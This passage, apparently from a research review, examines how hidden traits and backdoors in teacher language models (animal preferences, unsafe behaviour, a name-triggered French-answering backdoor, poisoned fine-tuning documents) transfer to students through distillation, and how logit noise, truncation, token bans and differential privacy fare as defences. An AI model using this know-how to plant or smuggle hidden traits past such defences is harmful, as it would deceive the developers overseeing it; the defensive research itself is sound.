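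A student can also train for too long on noisy data. With 500 lists of sampled tokens, the error in the student's vector was lowest after 100 updates, then rose as the student fitted the noise. With 8,000 lists, the error was lowest after 880 updates. Adding noise to the logits would probably also make students need more data, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They also note that the result may not hold for teachers with a system prompt or students that train their weights.

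### More examples bring the trait back

Ordinary students also acquire traits more strongly from larger datasets. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on restricted data from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. Language-model judges rated 10.7% of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. The rate for the control was 2.0%.

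More data also made the transferred trait more precise. With few examples, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. The teacher's own favourite gained more than any alternative for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 of 16 with 40,000. A small pilot test could therefore miss a trait that would appear clearly at full scale, with or without added noise.

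New examples increase transfer more than repeated ones, as the averaging argument predicts, because repeating a sample also repeats its error. Dong and colleagues kept the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were unique, and transfer rose with the number of unique examples. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students with high-rank adapters made 40 passes over 10,000 number lists but picked up less of a cat preference than similar students that made two passes over 25,800 lists.

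Feng and colleagues also largely settle the dispute over low-rank adapters. When all of a student's weights were trained on 25,800 lists, it named the cat only 3% of the time, but with 500,000 lists it acquired the preference strongly. The peak in transfer that earlier work found at intermediate ranks disappeared once the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. They have a different explanation for why more data increases transfer. They think a large dataset is hard to memorise and favours simpler solutions, which happen to include the trait. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that a defence tested on 10,000 examples could fail on 500,000.

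A developer can use the same relationship as a defence by reducing N instead of increasing s. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) distilled mathematical ability from teachers with hidden preferences for owls, wolves or elephants. They kept the training budget at 16,000 example presentations but used fewer unique examples, repeating each one more often. The students kept the maths gains of standard distillation but picked up much less of the animal preference. Unlike adding noise, this method doesn't change the teacher's outputs. But it helps only developers who want to avoid the trait, since a provider cannot control how many examples others collect.

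### Tests of noisy outputs and their cost

No published experiment appears to have added random noise to a teacher's logits and measured whether a hidden trait still transferred. The closest substitute tested is raising the temperature, which doesn't reliably reduce transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* showed this with a preference for eagles. The paper reasons that a high enough temperature would remove any signal by making the output nearly uniform, but such text would also be useless.

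They also found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used for training. With 10,000 examples per dataset, random variation in the teacher's numbers still affected transfer. Modest extra noise could therefore weaken transfer at this dataset size, even if more data would undo the protection.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) compared temperature sampling with greedy decoding, in which the teacher always writes its most probable token. The teachers received pictures of geometric shapes and wrote numbers from a range that depended on how many shapes they counted. Students trained on these numbers chose pictures of the teacher's favourite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students. The strength of transfer depended on the decoding method, the model and the animal.

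*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) provides better measurements of how much noise reduces capability. The researchers raised the temperature of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model while it solved maths word problems, then trained a smaller Llama model on its solutions. The table gives the teacher's accuracy at each temperature, with the corresponding noise under the Gumbel equivalence.

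| Temperature | Equivalent noise on each logit (standard deviation) | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 2.3 | 80.5% |
| 1.90 | 2.4 | 69.9% |
| 2.26 | 2.9 | 27.9% |

The noise of 6.3 in the worked example has more than twice the standard deviation of the noise in the last row. The comparison is approximate because Gumbel noise produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise.

With random noise, the student's accuracy fell below its pre-distillation level only when the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to about 20%. Random noise therefore has to severely reduce the teacher's accuracy before the teacher's solutions become useless for training. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also tested temperature sampling on maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. At similar teacher accuracy, temperature sampling reduced student accuracy less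 than logit changes trained for that purpose.

These experiments measured how much ability the student copied, not whether it picked up hidden traits. Traits might stop transferring at a lower or higher temperature than ability does. A high temperature also makes the teacher's answers worse for everyone who uses it. A company that distils its own model can avoid this by giving users clean answers and only the student noisy ones. It then only needs to measure how much ability the student loses.

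### Noise in the weights

Noise in a model's weights can have the opposite effect. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe added Gaussian noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B before the experiment began. They changed each weight matrix W according to

W ← W + σ · std(W) · ε

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries and ε is a matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1. They used σ = 0.10 for Gemma and σ = 0.15 for Llama, the strongest noise at which each model could still follow the instructions for writing numbers. In Llama they had to leave the attention weights unchanged.

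The teacher and student both started from the same noised copy. The teacher, which had an animal preference, wrote 30,000 valid number lists, and the student trained on them with the same settings as in the runs without noise. Over ten random seeds, the student's preference for the animal rose 1.9 times as much as without noise in Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama. The workshop abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives larger factors, 2.7 and 1.8.

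Hadley and Gultepe designed the experiment to test whether the trait passes to the student through meaningful associations. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Noise in the weights should blur such associations and weaken transfer. If the trait passes through accidental connections between animals and numbers, more noise should create more of them, and the student can use them because it has the same ones as the teacher. Transfer increased, which supports the second explanation.

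The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They tested only one version of the experiment, on two fairly small models, and don't claim to have proved that such noise drives transfer in unmodified models. They also compared each student with the noised model before training, not with a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, so the noise may simply have made the model's preferences easier to change.

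The result doesn't show that logit noise would also strengthen transfer. Hadley and Gultepe drew the weight noise once and kept it for every answer, so it became a fixed part of the model. The student had the same noise in its own weights. Fresh logit noise changes at every position, and the student has no copy of it.

Adding noise to only one model would be a different experiment, because the teacher and student would no longer share starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe suggest giving the two models different noise as a follow-up, but didn't test this.

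## Showing the student fewer of the teacher's probabilities

Truncation withholds the teacher's smaller probabilities and leaves the largest ones exact, whereas noise alters all of them. In top-k truncation, the student receives probabilities for only the teacher's k most probable tokens at each position. Developers usually do this to save storage, because modern vocabularies have 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published recipes with k between 10 and 128.

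Truncation could help block hidden traits because it removes rare tokens, but a trait can also shift the probabilities of common tokens, which the student still sees. For example, a teacher that prefers owls may give "owl" a slightly higher probability even in text unrelated to birds. A student that receives only the 30 most likely tokens per position will rarely see that difference.

### A five-token example

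Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, A to E, and a teacher without the trait gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. With k = 3, the student receives the first three. Most recipes then renormalize them, which means dividing each kept probability by the sum of all the kept ones:

q̃_i = q_i / Σ_{j in S} q_j

S is the set of kept tokens, and here the sum is 0.95. The table compares two traits this teacher could have. One triples the probability of the rare token E, and the other raises the logit of the common token B by 0.1.

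| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trait, all tokens | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| No trait, top 3 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | hidden | hidden |
| Trait triples E, all tokens | 49.0% | 29.4% | 14.7% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Trait triples E, top 3 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | hidden | hidden |
| Trait raises B, all tokens | 48.5% | 32.1% | 14.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Trait raises B, top 3 | 50.9% | 33.8% | 15.3% | hidden | hidden |

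The change in E vanishes, because the student receives the same three numbers as it would from the teacher without the trait. The change in B survives at full strength. If the provider skips the renormalization, the change in E still leaves a trace, because the three kept probabilities add up to 93.1% instead of 95%. That total shows that the hidden tokens gained about two points, but not which of them did.

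With k = 1, renormalization turns the top token's probability into 100%, so all three teachers in the table look the same. The trait can show only where it changes which token comes first. At this position, B's logit must rise by ln(0.50 / 0.30) = 0.51 to overtake A, but where A leads B by only 31% to 30%, a rise of 0.033 is enough. These near-ties are the divergence tokens described earlier, so k = 1 confines the trait to a few positions without removing it. This fits the findings that the cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable number, and that Madl's students learned a brand preference from the top token alone.

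### Hard labels as a barrier

A provider that releases only text gives the student hard labels, but a sampled token is not always the top token. In the example, E would make up about 100 of 10,000 sampled tokens without the trait and 300 with it, so a large sample still reveals the change. If the provider samples from only the top three tokens, E never appears, but B still appears more often than it should.

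The original owl students learned from sampled text, so hard labels do not completely prevent transfer. *Beyond Owls* shows that they can still greatly reduce it for complicated traits. In one experiment, the teacher learned to imitate a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The student then trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, after the researchers had removed everything containing digits. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most probable tokens explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student that trained on sampled tokens explained none of it, but still learned the output format. It always replied with four whole numbers, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time.

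The researchers also tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They trained students on its number lists, using its top 32 probabilities and keeping only the 29 tokens that occur in valid lists, so the students saw no tokens related to French or names. After 90,000 lists, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the trigger and never without it. The backdoor also transferred from a different teacher through sampled tokens, but with a dataset 50 times larger. That student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

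Letter counting transferred easily through sampled text. A teacher trained to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, and students trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at letter counting. Restricting the adapters in both models to the attention layers raised this to 59.8%. Letter counting may have transferred more easily than the random network because the original model could already count letters a little but had no prior exposure to the network. Hard labels therefore mean that some traits need far more examples to transfer, but someone who distils a model with millions of examples may well transfer them without noticing.

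Sharing the teacher's probabilities also weakens the defence of using fewer unique examples, described in the previous section. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, students that received the teacher's full probabilities on a few hundred distinct texts, repeated many times, acquired about 90% as much of a preference as students given 20,000 texts. Unlike sampled tokens, exact probabilities have no sampling error to average out.

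### What a truncated loss leaves free

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a renormalized loss does not limit how much probability the student gives to tokens outside the kept set.

The core of the proof is short. The student's renormalized probabilities depend only on the differences between its kept logits, because

p̃_i / p̃_j = exp(z_i − z_j)

Adding the same constant to every kept logit leaves these ratios, and therefore the loss, unchanged. But it changes the probabilities of the kept tokens relative to the hidden ones. Suppose a student matches the five-token teacher perfectly, and its logits for A, B and C are then lowered by ln 19, or about 2.94. Its probabilities for A through E become 26.3%, 15.8%, 7.9%, 40% and 10%. The truncated loss is still zero, although the rare token E is now ten times as likely as in the teacher.

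A real student can't set each logit freely, because all its logits come from one hidden state h through z_i = w_i · h. The loss depends only on the components of h along the differences between the kept tokens' rows w_i. With k = 64 and a hidden state of 2,048 dimensions, these differences span at most 63 directions. The gradient is zero in the remaining 1,985 or more directions, although moving h along them generally changes the total probability of the tokens that weren't kept.

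Khanbayov and Kurban trained Llama-3.2-1B on only the probabilities that a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, gave to its 256 most likely tokens. The teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the top 256. After training, the student gave those tokens 7.8%, which was further from the teacher than where it had started. A student trained on the full distribution gave them 4.7%. Adding the usual loss on the actual next token lowered the truncated student's share to 5.4%. Keeping more tokens also reduced the gap, partly because it left less probability outside the kept set.

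The researchers note that the proof covers only a single position, while all positions share the same weights. A weight change that doesn't affect the loss at one position may raise it at another. In the example with k = 64, once about 33 positions are counted together, no direction of weight change leaves the loss unaffected at all of them. The loss still doesn't measure the hidden probability at any position.

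Khanbayov and Kurban didn't study hidden traits, so applying their results to such traits is an inference. The missing restraint doesn't by itself push the student towards the trait. But if matching the kept tokens moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, the student may start to favour "owl" as well, and a renormalized loss wouldn't oppose this even if "owl" never appeared among the kept tokens.

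Skipping the renormalization changes the incentives. The loss then compares the original probabilities, taken over the full vocabulary, but only for the kept tokens:

L = Σ_{i in S} q_i (log q_i − log p_i)

The student lowers this loss by moving probability from the hidden tokens to the kept ones. The loss is lowest when the hidden tokens have zero probability, which in the example means probabilities of 52.6%, 31.6%, 15.8%, 0% and 0%. This version suppresses a trait token that falls outside the top k, but it trains the student to give a trait token in the top k a higher probability than the teacher does.

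### Hiding the distribution is not blocking the trait

A provider may truncate its outputs to keep the rest of the distribution secret, and there is an exact threshold for when this fails. If h is now the teacher's hidden state, each pair of kept tokens gives one equation (ignoring any fixed bias terms):

log(q̃_i / q̃_j) = (w_i − w_j) · h

Keeping k tokens gives at most k − 1 independent equations, while h has d unknown entries. Someone who knows the teacher's output layer can therefore solve for h, and compute every withheld probability, only if k is at least d + 1. If the hidden state in the five-token example had two dimensions, the probabilities of three tokens would be enough to work out the other two.

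The threshold was already known, and Khanbayov and Kurban tested it on seven open models whose dimension d ranged from 2,048 to 8,192. They recovered the full distribution from k = d + 1 tokens on all seven, and on two Llama models the error was already negligible at k = d. The published recipes they checked used k values 14 to 500 times too small for recovery, so by this standard truncation hides a great deal.

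But the threshold applies to one position at a time, and a trait can act at all of them. Suppose the trait adds the same vector v to the teacher's hidden state at every position. The log-ratio of two kept tokens then changes by (w_i − w_j) · v. With k = 32, one position reveals v along at most 31 directions. The next position keeps different tokens and so reveals other directions. A hundred positions could supply 3,100 equations, enough to determine a vector with 2,048 entries if the directions differ enough. A student from the same base model can also use its starting weights to compute the ratios without the trait and compare them with the teacher's.

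This calculation simplifies how traits work, and nobody has tested it directly, but it explains how k = 32 could keep nearly every full distribution secret and still transfer a backdoor.

### Truncation in the Pythia models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contains the most direct test of truncation against a hidden preference. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-160M on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love bears. This raised the probability of "bear" after prompts such as "My favorite animal species is the" from 0.1% to 27.6%.

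The student, a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, continued passages of ordinary text. At each position in its continuations, the student trained on the teacher's K largest next-token probabilities, without renormalization. The researchers excluded every continuation that named an animal. They trained control students the same way, with the same K, but with a teacher whose documents mentioned no animals.

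The bear preference transferred at every reported K, from 2 to the full vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Transfer was strongest at K between 5 and 30, so showing the student less of the teacher's distribution could make the problem worse. With K = 1, all the students became much worse at predicting ordinary text (their perplexity rose more than fivefold) and the researchers excluded them, so we don't know whether showing a single token is safe.

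The paper doesn't establish why transfer peaks at small K. The loss without renormalization may contribute, because it inflates the probability of "bear" in contexts where the teacher ranks it highly and suppresses it elsewhere. The test prompts ask for the kind of sentence in which "bear" would rank highly. If this is the reason, transfer might not peak at small K with a renormalized loss.

The researchers then removed the names of ten animals from the loss by excluding 43 tokens, which covered the singular, plural and capitalized forms that the tokenizer stores as a single token. They chose the top ten from the remaining tokens. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control. The animal names had therefore transmitted much of the preference, even though "bear" was not among the 20 tokens that appeared most often in the teacher's top ten. The teacher rarely placed words related to bears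 in its top ten, but it did so more than a hundred times as often as the untouched model.

It isn't clear what carried the rest of the preference. Some spellings, such as "Bears" at the start of a text, take two tokens and stayed in the loss. Other words with a related meaning may have stayed in it too. Part of the preference may also have passed through unrelated tokens, as it does in number lists.

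The preference transferred about equally well from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and in the other direction, except at K = 10, where the smaller teacher transferred about twice as much. But when the researchers removed the animal names, almost nothing passed from the 160M teacher to the 410M student. This suggests that the animal names carry the preference to any student, while the rest of the transfer depends on the teacher and student having the same base model.

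The results don't depend on the unusual step of having the student write the training text. At the four values of K the researchers tried, students trained on real text acquired about as much of the preference as those trained on their own, and transfer peaked at the same K. Preferences for lions, eagles, three trees and three colours followed much the same pattern. Removing the names of ten trees or ten colours sharply reduced transfer but didn't eliminate it, except that the preference for pine, which had transferred little to begin with, still transferred mostly as before.

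This trait was less hidden than an owl preference in a list of numbers, because the signal included the teacher's probabilities for "bear". In the runs from the 160M to the 410M model, "bear" was among the top 1,000 tokens at 28% of positions. A developer who filters the text for animals would miss this signal, because the word doesn't have to appear in the text.

### Banning tokens and characters

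A ban is a truncation that selects tokens by identity instead of rank. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the teacher samples from

p(i) / Σ_{j in A} p(j)

and the ratio between any two allowed tokens stays the same. In the five-token example, banning B removes the trait that raised B but lets the change in E through. Bans can therefore catch rare tokens that are known to carry a trait, as long as nothing else carries it.

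Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested the effect of banning a trait's outlets one at a time. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B one of 16 traits (a love of one of eight rare animals or a focus on one of eight emotions). The models then extended lists in six wordless formats, including three-digit numbers, punctuation marks, DNA-like strings and short lines of code.

In their first test, the researchers found the character that the trait teacher overused most in a particular position, compared with a neutral teacher. They banned it in that position, generated new lists and repeated the search. A teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 too often as the second digit. When they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. The search ended there because no other character's overuse exceeded the noise threshold.

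With traits set by a system prompt, the teacher overused some character in 131 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format. In 102 of those, a new overused character appeared after the first was banned, while 24 runs with neutral prompts produced none. These chains of replacements were usually short in Llama, and in Qwen their length depended on the format. For emotion traits in Qwen, the median chain had 3 links with numbers and at least 16 with hexadecimal digits. Some of the new characters reflected a general effect of having any strong preference. But when Kim and Choi applied the same bans to eight animal teachers, they could still match the output to the right animal in 45 of 48 cases, compared with 6 expected by chance.

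The second test banned the format's entire vocabulary, such as every digit in a list of numbers. The snail teacher then began to write "snail", which made up 1.9% of its list items. When the researchers banned the name, fragments such as "sna" rose to 2.6%. When they also banned its first three letters, two-letter fragments made up 2.4%. The test conditions are extreme, because nobody can write a list of numbers without digits, and an ordinary filter would discard these answers.

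Unlike prompted teachers, teachers that acquired the trait through fine-tuning didn't overuse any character beyond the threshold in any of 144 combinations, although their threshold was 2 to 16 times higher. When the researchers banned the format's vocabulary, the animal's name appeared, and when they banned the name, other words with the same beginning appeared. After they banned that beginning too, they found no further signs of the trait. Kim and Choi attribute this to the fine-tuning, which had mainly taught the model to favour the first fragment of the name. A ban can therefore block a trait that amounts to a preference for one token, but a developer who doesn't know the trait can't tell in advance whether it does.

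The most important test of a defence is what the student learns. Kim and Choi trained students on numbers from a raven teacher and a snail teacher, and measured how much more the first student favoured "raven" over "snail" than the second did. Banning four characters at particular places in both teachers' numbers cut this difference by 36%, and banning fourteen cut it by 74%. The internal intervention that the researchers recommend, which replaced the activity of 20 attention heads in the teacher with activity from a neutral teacher, cut it by 52%. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the wider ban or the internal intervention works better.

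These percentages also describe a weak effect, since without any ban the odds of "raven" against "snail" differed by only about 1.7% between the two students. The experiment covers one pair of animals, one model and two sets of bans, so the same bans might do less against a strong preference.

Visible differences in the data poorly predicted what the students learned. Under the fourteen-character ban, the difference between the teachers' character frequencies was still 81% of its original size, but transfer fell to a quarter of its original level. Resampling the lists so that both teachers had the same average first digit removed an obvious difference but didn't measurably reduce transfer. Removing the 12% of tokens where the two teachers' probabilities diverged left only 14% of the transfer. Finding those tokens requires a second teacher with a different trait, which a developer who doesn't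 suspect a hidden trait won't have.

### What truncation costs

Researchers disagree on whether truncation harms the student. Khanbayov and Kurban cite several groups, including Peng and colleagues, that found it harmless or even helpful. But Busbridge and colleagues measured a loss of 0.11 nats at k = 128, and Zaidi and colleagues found that truncation made the student's confidence less reliable. Shen and colleagues found that it could drop the token that determines how a model uses a tool, even when the kept tokens held 99.99% of the probability.

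Khanbayov and Kurban's own experiments also gave mixed results. Training Llama-3.2-1B on only the top 256 tokens from a larger Llama raised the student's perplexity by about 4% compared with training on the full distribution. With the top 1,024 tokens, a Gemma student did 8% worse than with the full distribution, but two Qwen students did slightly better. Khanbayov and Kurban predicted that truncation would harm the student more where the teacher ranks unlikely tokens consistently across different texts, but their tests refuted this.

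Truncation did much more harm when the student wrote its own training text. With k = 100 and a Qwen teacher, it increased the divergence between student and teacher from 0.42 to 0.45 at positions where the teacher was fairly certain, and from 0.59 to 4.03 where the teacher was uncertain. Truncation discards more at uncertain positions because the probability is spread over many tokens.

The best k also depends on the task. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a trade-off between coverage and sharpness. A small k gives the student a clear target but often leaves out the token that actually comes next in the training text, while a large k includes it but spreads the target more thinly. The best overall results came from using the teacher's probabilities only on general text and training on the actual next token for maths and code. This removes the teacher's influence from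 part of the data without lowering overall performance, so it could give a trait fewer opportunities to transfer. Nobody has tested that, and the general text would still carry the teacher's signal.

The Pythia experiments are the only ones here that measured both transfer and perplexity while varying K. Perplexity rose steadily as K fell, even for control students. The 410M control students with a 160M teacher had 1.73 times the untrained student's perplexity when K covered the full vocabulary, and 3.13 times when K was 1. Reducing K from the full vocabulary to between 5 and 30 therefore made the 160M students worse at ordinary text and gave them more of the teacher's preference.

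## Differential privacy in training

Differential privacy (DP) changes how a model trains, unlike logit noise and truncation, which change what the teacher releases. DP provably limits how much any single record can alter the trained model, whatever the data contain, so a developer doesn't need to know which trait to look for. But this guarantee covers one record at a time, and a teacher's trait usually affects everything the teacher writes, so the protection depends on what counts as a record.

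### From one record to many

Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M, such as a training run, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible results. With a small ε, one record barely matters. The δ is roughly the chance that the bound fails, and developers keep it very small.

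Let S be the set of outcomes in which the student names the owl in most of its answers, and suppose this happens in 1% of training runs without a certain record. Adding the record can raise the chance to at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3, plus δ. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the bound no longer limits this outcome.

Once a training run has produced differentially private weights, anyone can sample from the model, publish the samples or train other models on them without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't use the original data again. This property is called immunity to post-processing.

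The guarantee weakens quickly when it has to cover several records at once. If D and D′ differ by k records, changing one into the other takes k single-record steps, and each step multiplies the bound by e^ε, for a total factor of e^(kε). This property is known as group privacy. For ten records at ε = 0.1, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. For 10,000 records at ε = 1, it is e^10,000, a number with 4,343 digits. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a bound with a factor that large gives no useful protection.

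### DP-SGD line by line

Most developers who train neural networks under this guarantee use DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Anshumaan, Chauhan and Choudhary (2026), in *Privacy Backdoors and the Tightness of DP-SGD*, set out the algorithm. It needs a dataset of n examples, an average batch size B, a clip norm C, a noise multiplier s and a learning rate η, and it repeats these lines at every step:

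1. Draw a random batch. Each example enters it with probability B / n, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than C, without changing its direction: ḡ_i = g_i × min(1, C / ‖g_i‖).
4. Add up the shortened gradients and add noise: G = Σ ḡ_i + ξ. The vector ξ holds one Gaussian random number for every weight, each with standard deviation sC.
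5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − (η / B) G.

One example can change the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of sC in every direction, so nobody who sees G can reliably tell whether the example was in the batch. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and gives ε for a chosen δ. The final weights depend on the data only through the noisy sums, so they have the same guarantee.

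In practice, one training record usually influences a model less than ε allows. Anshumaan and colleagues note that researchers who attack a DP-SGD model using only its final weights typically detect at most a quarter of the permitted leakage. Companies rely on this gap between permitted and detected leakage when they choose a loose guarantee, such as ε = 8 or 9. The gap shrinks if someone has tampered with the starting weights so that they capture particular training examples. Anshumaan and colleagues detected 64–72% of the permitted leakage in such a test, so a developer who downloads a base model from an unknown source can't count on the gap.

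### Treating the teacher's outputs as records

Suppose a student trains with DP-SGD on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for owls, and each list counts as one record. The guarantee compares this student with one trained on 9,999 of the lists, so it can hold even if both students learn the preference. To limit transfer of the preference, the developer would have to compare the student with one trained on lists from a teacher without it. Every list might then be different, and the factor of e^10,000 would apply again.

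Kifer and colleagues warn that differential privacy doesn't necessarily hide a secret contained in many people's data. For example, a person's genome reveals information about close relatives, so removing one family member's record may not hide what the others' records show. A hidden trait is this sort of secret because it is contained in thousands of number lists.

DP is designed to allow this kind of learning, so that researchers can study populations while individuals stay protected. In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2018) took census-style records of 30,718 adults and added DP noise to simple counts, such as the number of women in each occupation. He then used the noisy counts to build a classifier that guessed a person's occupation or marital status from their other details. Its accuracy fell only gradually as the noise grew, and at ε = 0.01 it still did better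 than a trivial guess. It was about as accurate for people whose records had not been used to build it. The noise was large enough to mask any one person but small compared with the counts for the whole population.

Some researchers already distil language models this way. In *DP-OPD*, Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) trained a small student on private Yelp reviews and patent abstracts. The student wrote continuations of the private texts, a larger teacher supplied probabilities for every token, and DP-SGD limited the effect of each review or abstract on the student. The teacher stayed fixed, and its probabilities used none of the privacy budget. That accounting is correct for protecting the private texts, but the guarantee doesn't limit what the student learns from the teacher. A hidden trait in the teacher could affect the student through every review or abstract while the student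 still met the privacy guarantee at ε = 2.

### Why a shared direction survives the noise

The group-privacy bound is a worst case, so it doesn't show that the trait will transfer to the student, but a rough calculation of the noise in DP-SGD suggests that it will. Let u be the direction in the student's weights that strengthens the trait. Let m be how far the average clipped gradient pushes the student along u, compared with training on data from a teacher without the trait.

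A batch of B examples pushes the student by about mB along u, and T steps push it by mBT. The noise along u has a standard deviation of sC at each step. Its variance adds up over the steps, so after T steps its standard deviation is sC√T. The learning rate scales both equally and cancels out, which leaves

signal / noise ≈ mBT / (sC√T) = mB√T / (sC)

With m = 0.01, B = 256, T = 400 and s = C = 1, the ratio is 0.01 × 256 × 20 ≈ 51. The trait's push at each step is only 1% of the largest gradient that clipping allows, but over the whole run it adds up to about 51 times the noise along the same direction. The consistent push accumulates while the noise partly cancels across steps, as it does when added to the teacher's outputs.

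The table shows what more noise would do, with ε from standard privacy accounting for 10,000 records and δ = 0.00001.

| Noise multiplier s | ε for one record | Trait signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3.7 | 51 |
| 2 | about 1.2 | 26 |
| 51 | about 0.03 | 1 |

A respectable privacy guarantee for each record therefore leaves the trait clearly detectable. Reducing the ratio to 1 requires about 25 times as much noise as a guarantee of ε = 1.2 does.

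The trait survives even though the noise is much larger overall than the gradients, because the noise is spread over millions of directions. A rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, like the ones in many of the animal experiments, has about 20 million weights. At s = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 4,500 at each step, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. But the noise's typical size along any one direction is only 1. The noise in the other directions can still harm the student by changing its weights at random. At s = 51, the noise vector would be about 230,000 long, which would probably ruin the student before hiding the trait became worthwhile.

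The calculation assumes that u and m stay the same throughout training. In a real network, the useful direction turns as the weights change, and the noise may move the student's weights to where the trait's push is weaker. A high ratio shows only that the noise along u is too small to cancel the push, not how strongly the student will express the trait.

An m of about 0.01 is plausible, at least in the digit classifier, where Kitkana and Arora measured an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the student's updates and the trait's direction. With their batches of 1,024 images and about 295 steps, the ratio would be about 130 at s = C = 1 if the average clipped gradient had length 1. If the gradients of different examples largely cancelled out and the average had length 0.1, the ratio would be 13. They trained without DP, so this is only a check on the order of magnitude.

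There is also evidence from language models that a teacher's examples share a direction. When Blank and colleagues averaged gradients over 1,024 prompts, numbers from the cat-loving teacher pushed the student's activations towards the cat vector more than neutral numbers did. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) use the shared direction to find the trait. They prove that a student's weight changes alone are enough to recover it, because the trait stays the same across the teacher's datasets while the tasks vary. They then recovered animal preferences without being told which animals to look for. DP-SGD suppresses what is peculiar to one example, so a trait that many examples share is unusually likely to survive it.

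### Could the noise block transfer anyway?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a student with DP and measured whether it picked up a hidden trait. Several comparisons of defences did not include DP. Prasanna and colleagues tested using fewer unique examples, mixing in trusted data, and inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the student doesn't show it when not asked. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing, freezing layers, stopping early and a penalty for drifting from the base model. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested five defences, none of them DP, against a related problem in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a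 model harmful in general.

DP might work better than the calculation suggests, because its noise would make Adam behave much more like plain SGD, which didn't transfer preferences in the tests by Blank and colleagues. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. DP adds noise of the same size to every weight's gradient, and that noise is much larger than nearly all the gradients, so Adam would divide almost every update by the same number.

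But another of their experiments suggests the opposite. When they froze the tenth of the adapter weights with the largest gradients and scaled all the others equally, the preference transferred. Adam might do something similar under DP if the largest gradients still stood out from the noise, because it would shrink those updates and scale the rest alike. Clipping alone wouldn't affect this, since it shrinks an example's whole gradient and leaves the proportions between weights unchanged.

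The Pythia results also make it uncertain whether SGD blocks transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also reports transfer with SGD after tuning its settings, although Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with those settings. A proper test would therefore need to train some students with DP-SGD and others with a DP version of Adam, tuning the learning rate separately for each. It would also need students trained with clipping but no noise, to show whether clipping or noise was responsible for any protection.

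### Treating the teacher's training examples as records

DP is more useful when the developer applies it to the teacher's training, before the teacher generates any data. Suppose someone adds ten poisoned documents to the teacher's fine-tuning data, and the developer trains with ε = 0.1 per document. If 1% of training runs without those documents would produce a teacher with the unwanted trait, at most about 2.7% of runs with them would, plus a small addition for δ.

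Because differential privacy is immune to post-processing, this limit also covers the datasets that the teacher generates, the students trained on them, and every later generation of students. The limit holds whether or not the students share the teacher's starting weights or have access to its full output probabilities. It also doesn't weaken as the students collect more samples, whereas the protection from adding noise to the outputs does, which is that method's main weakness. The developer only has to keep the poisoned documents from reaching the students by another route.

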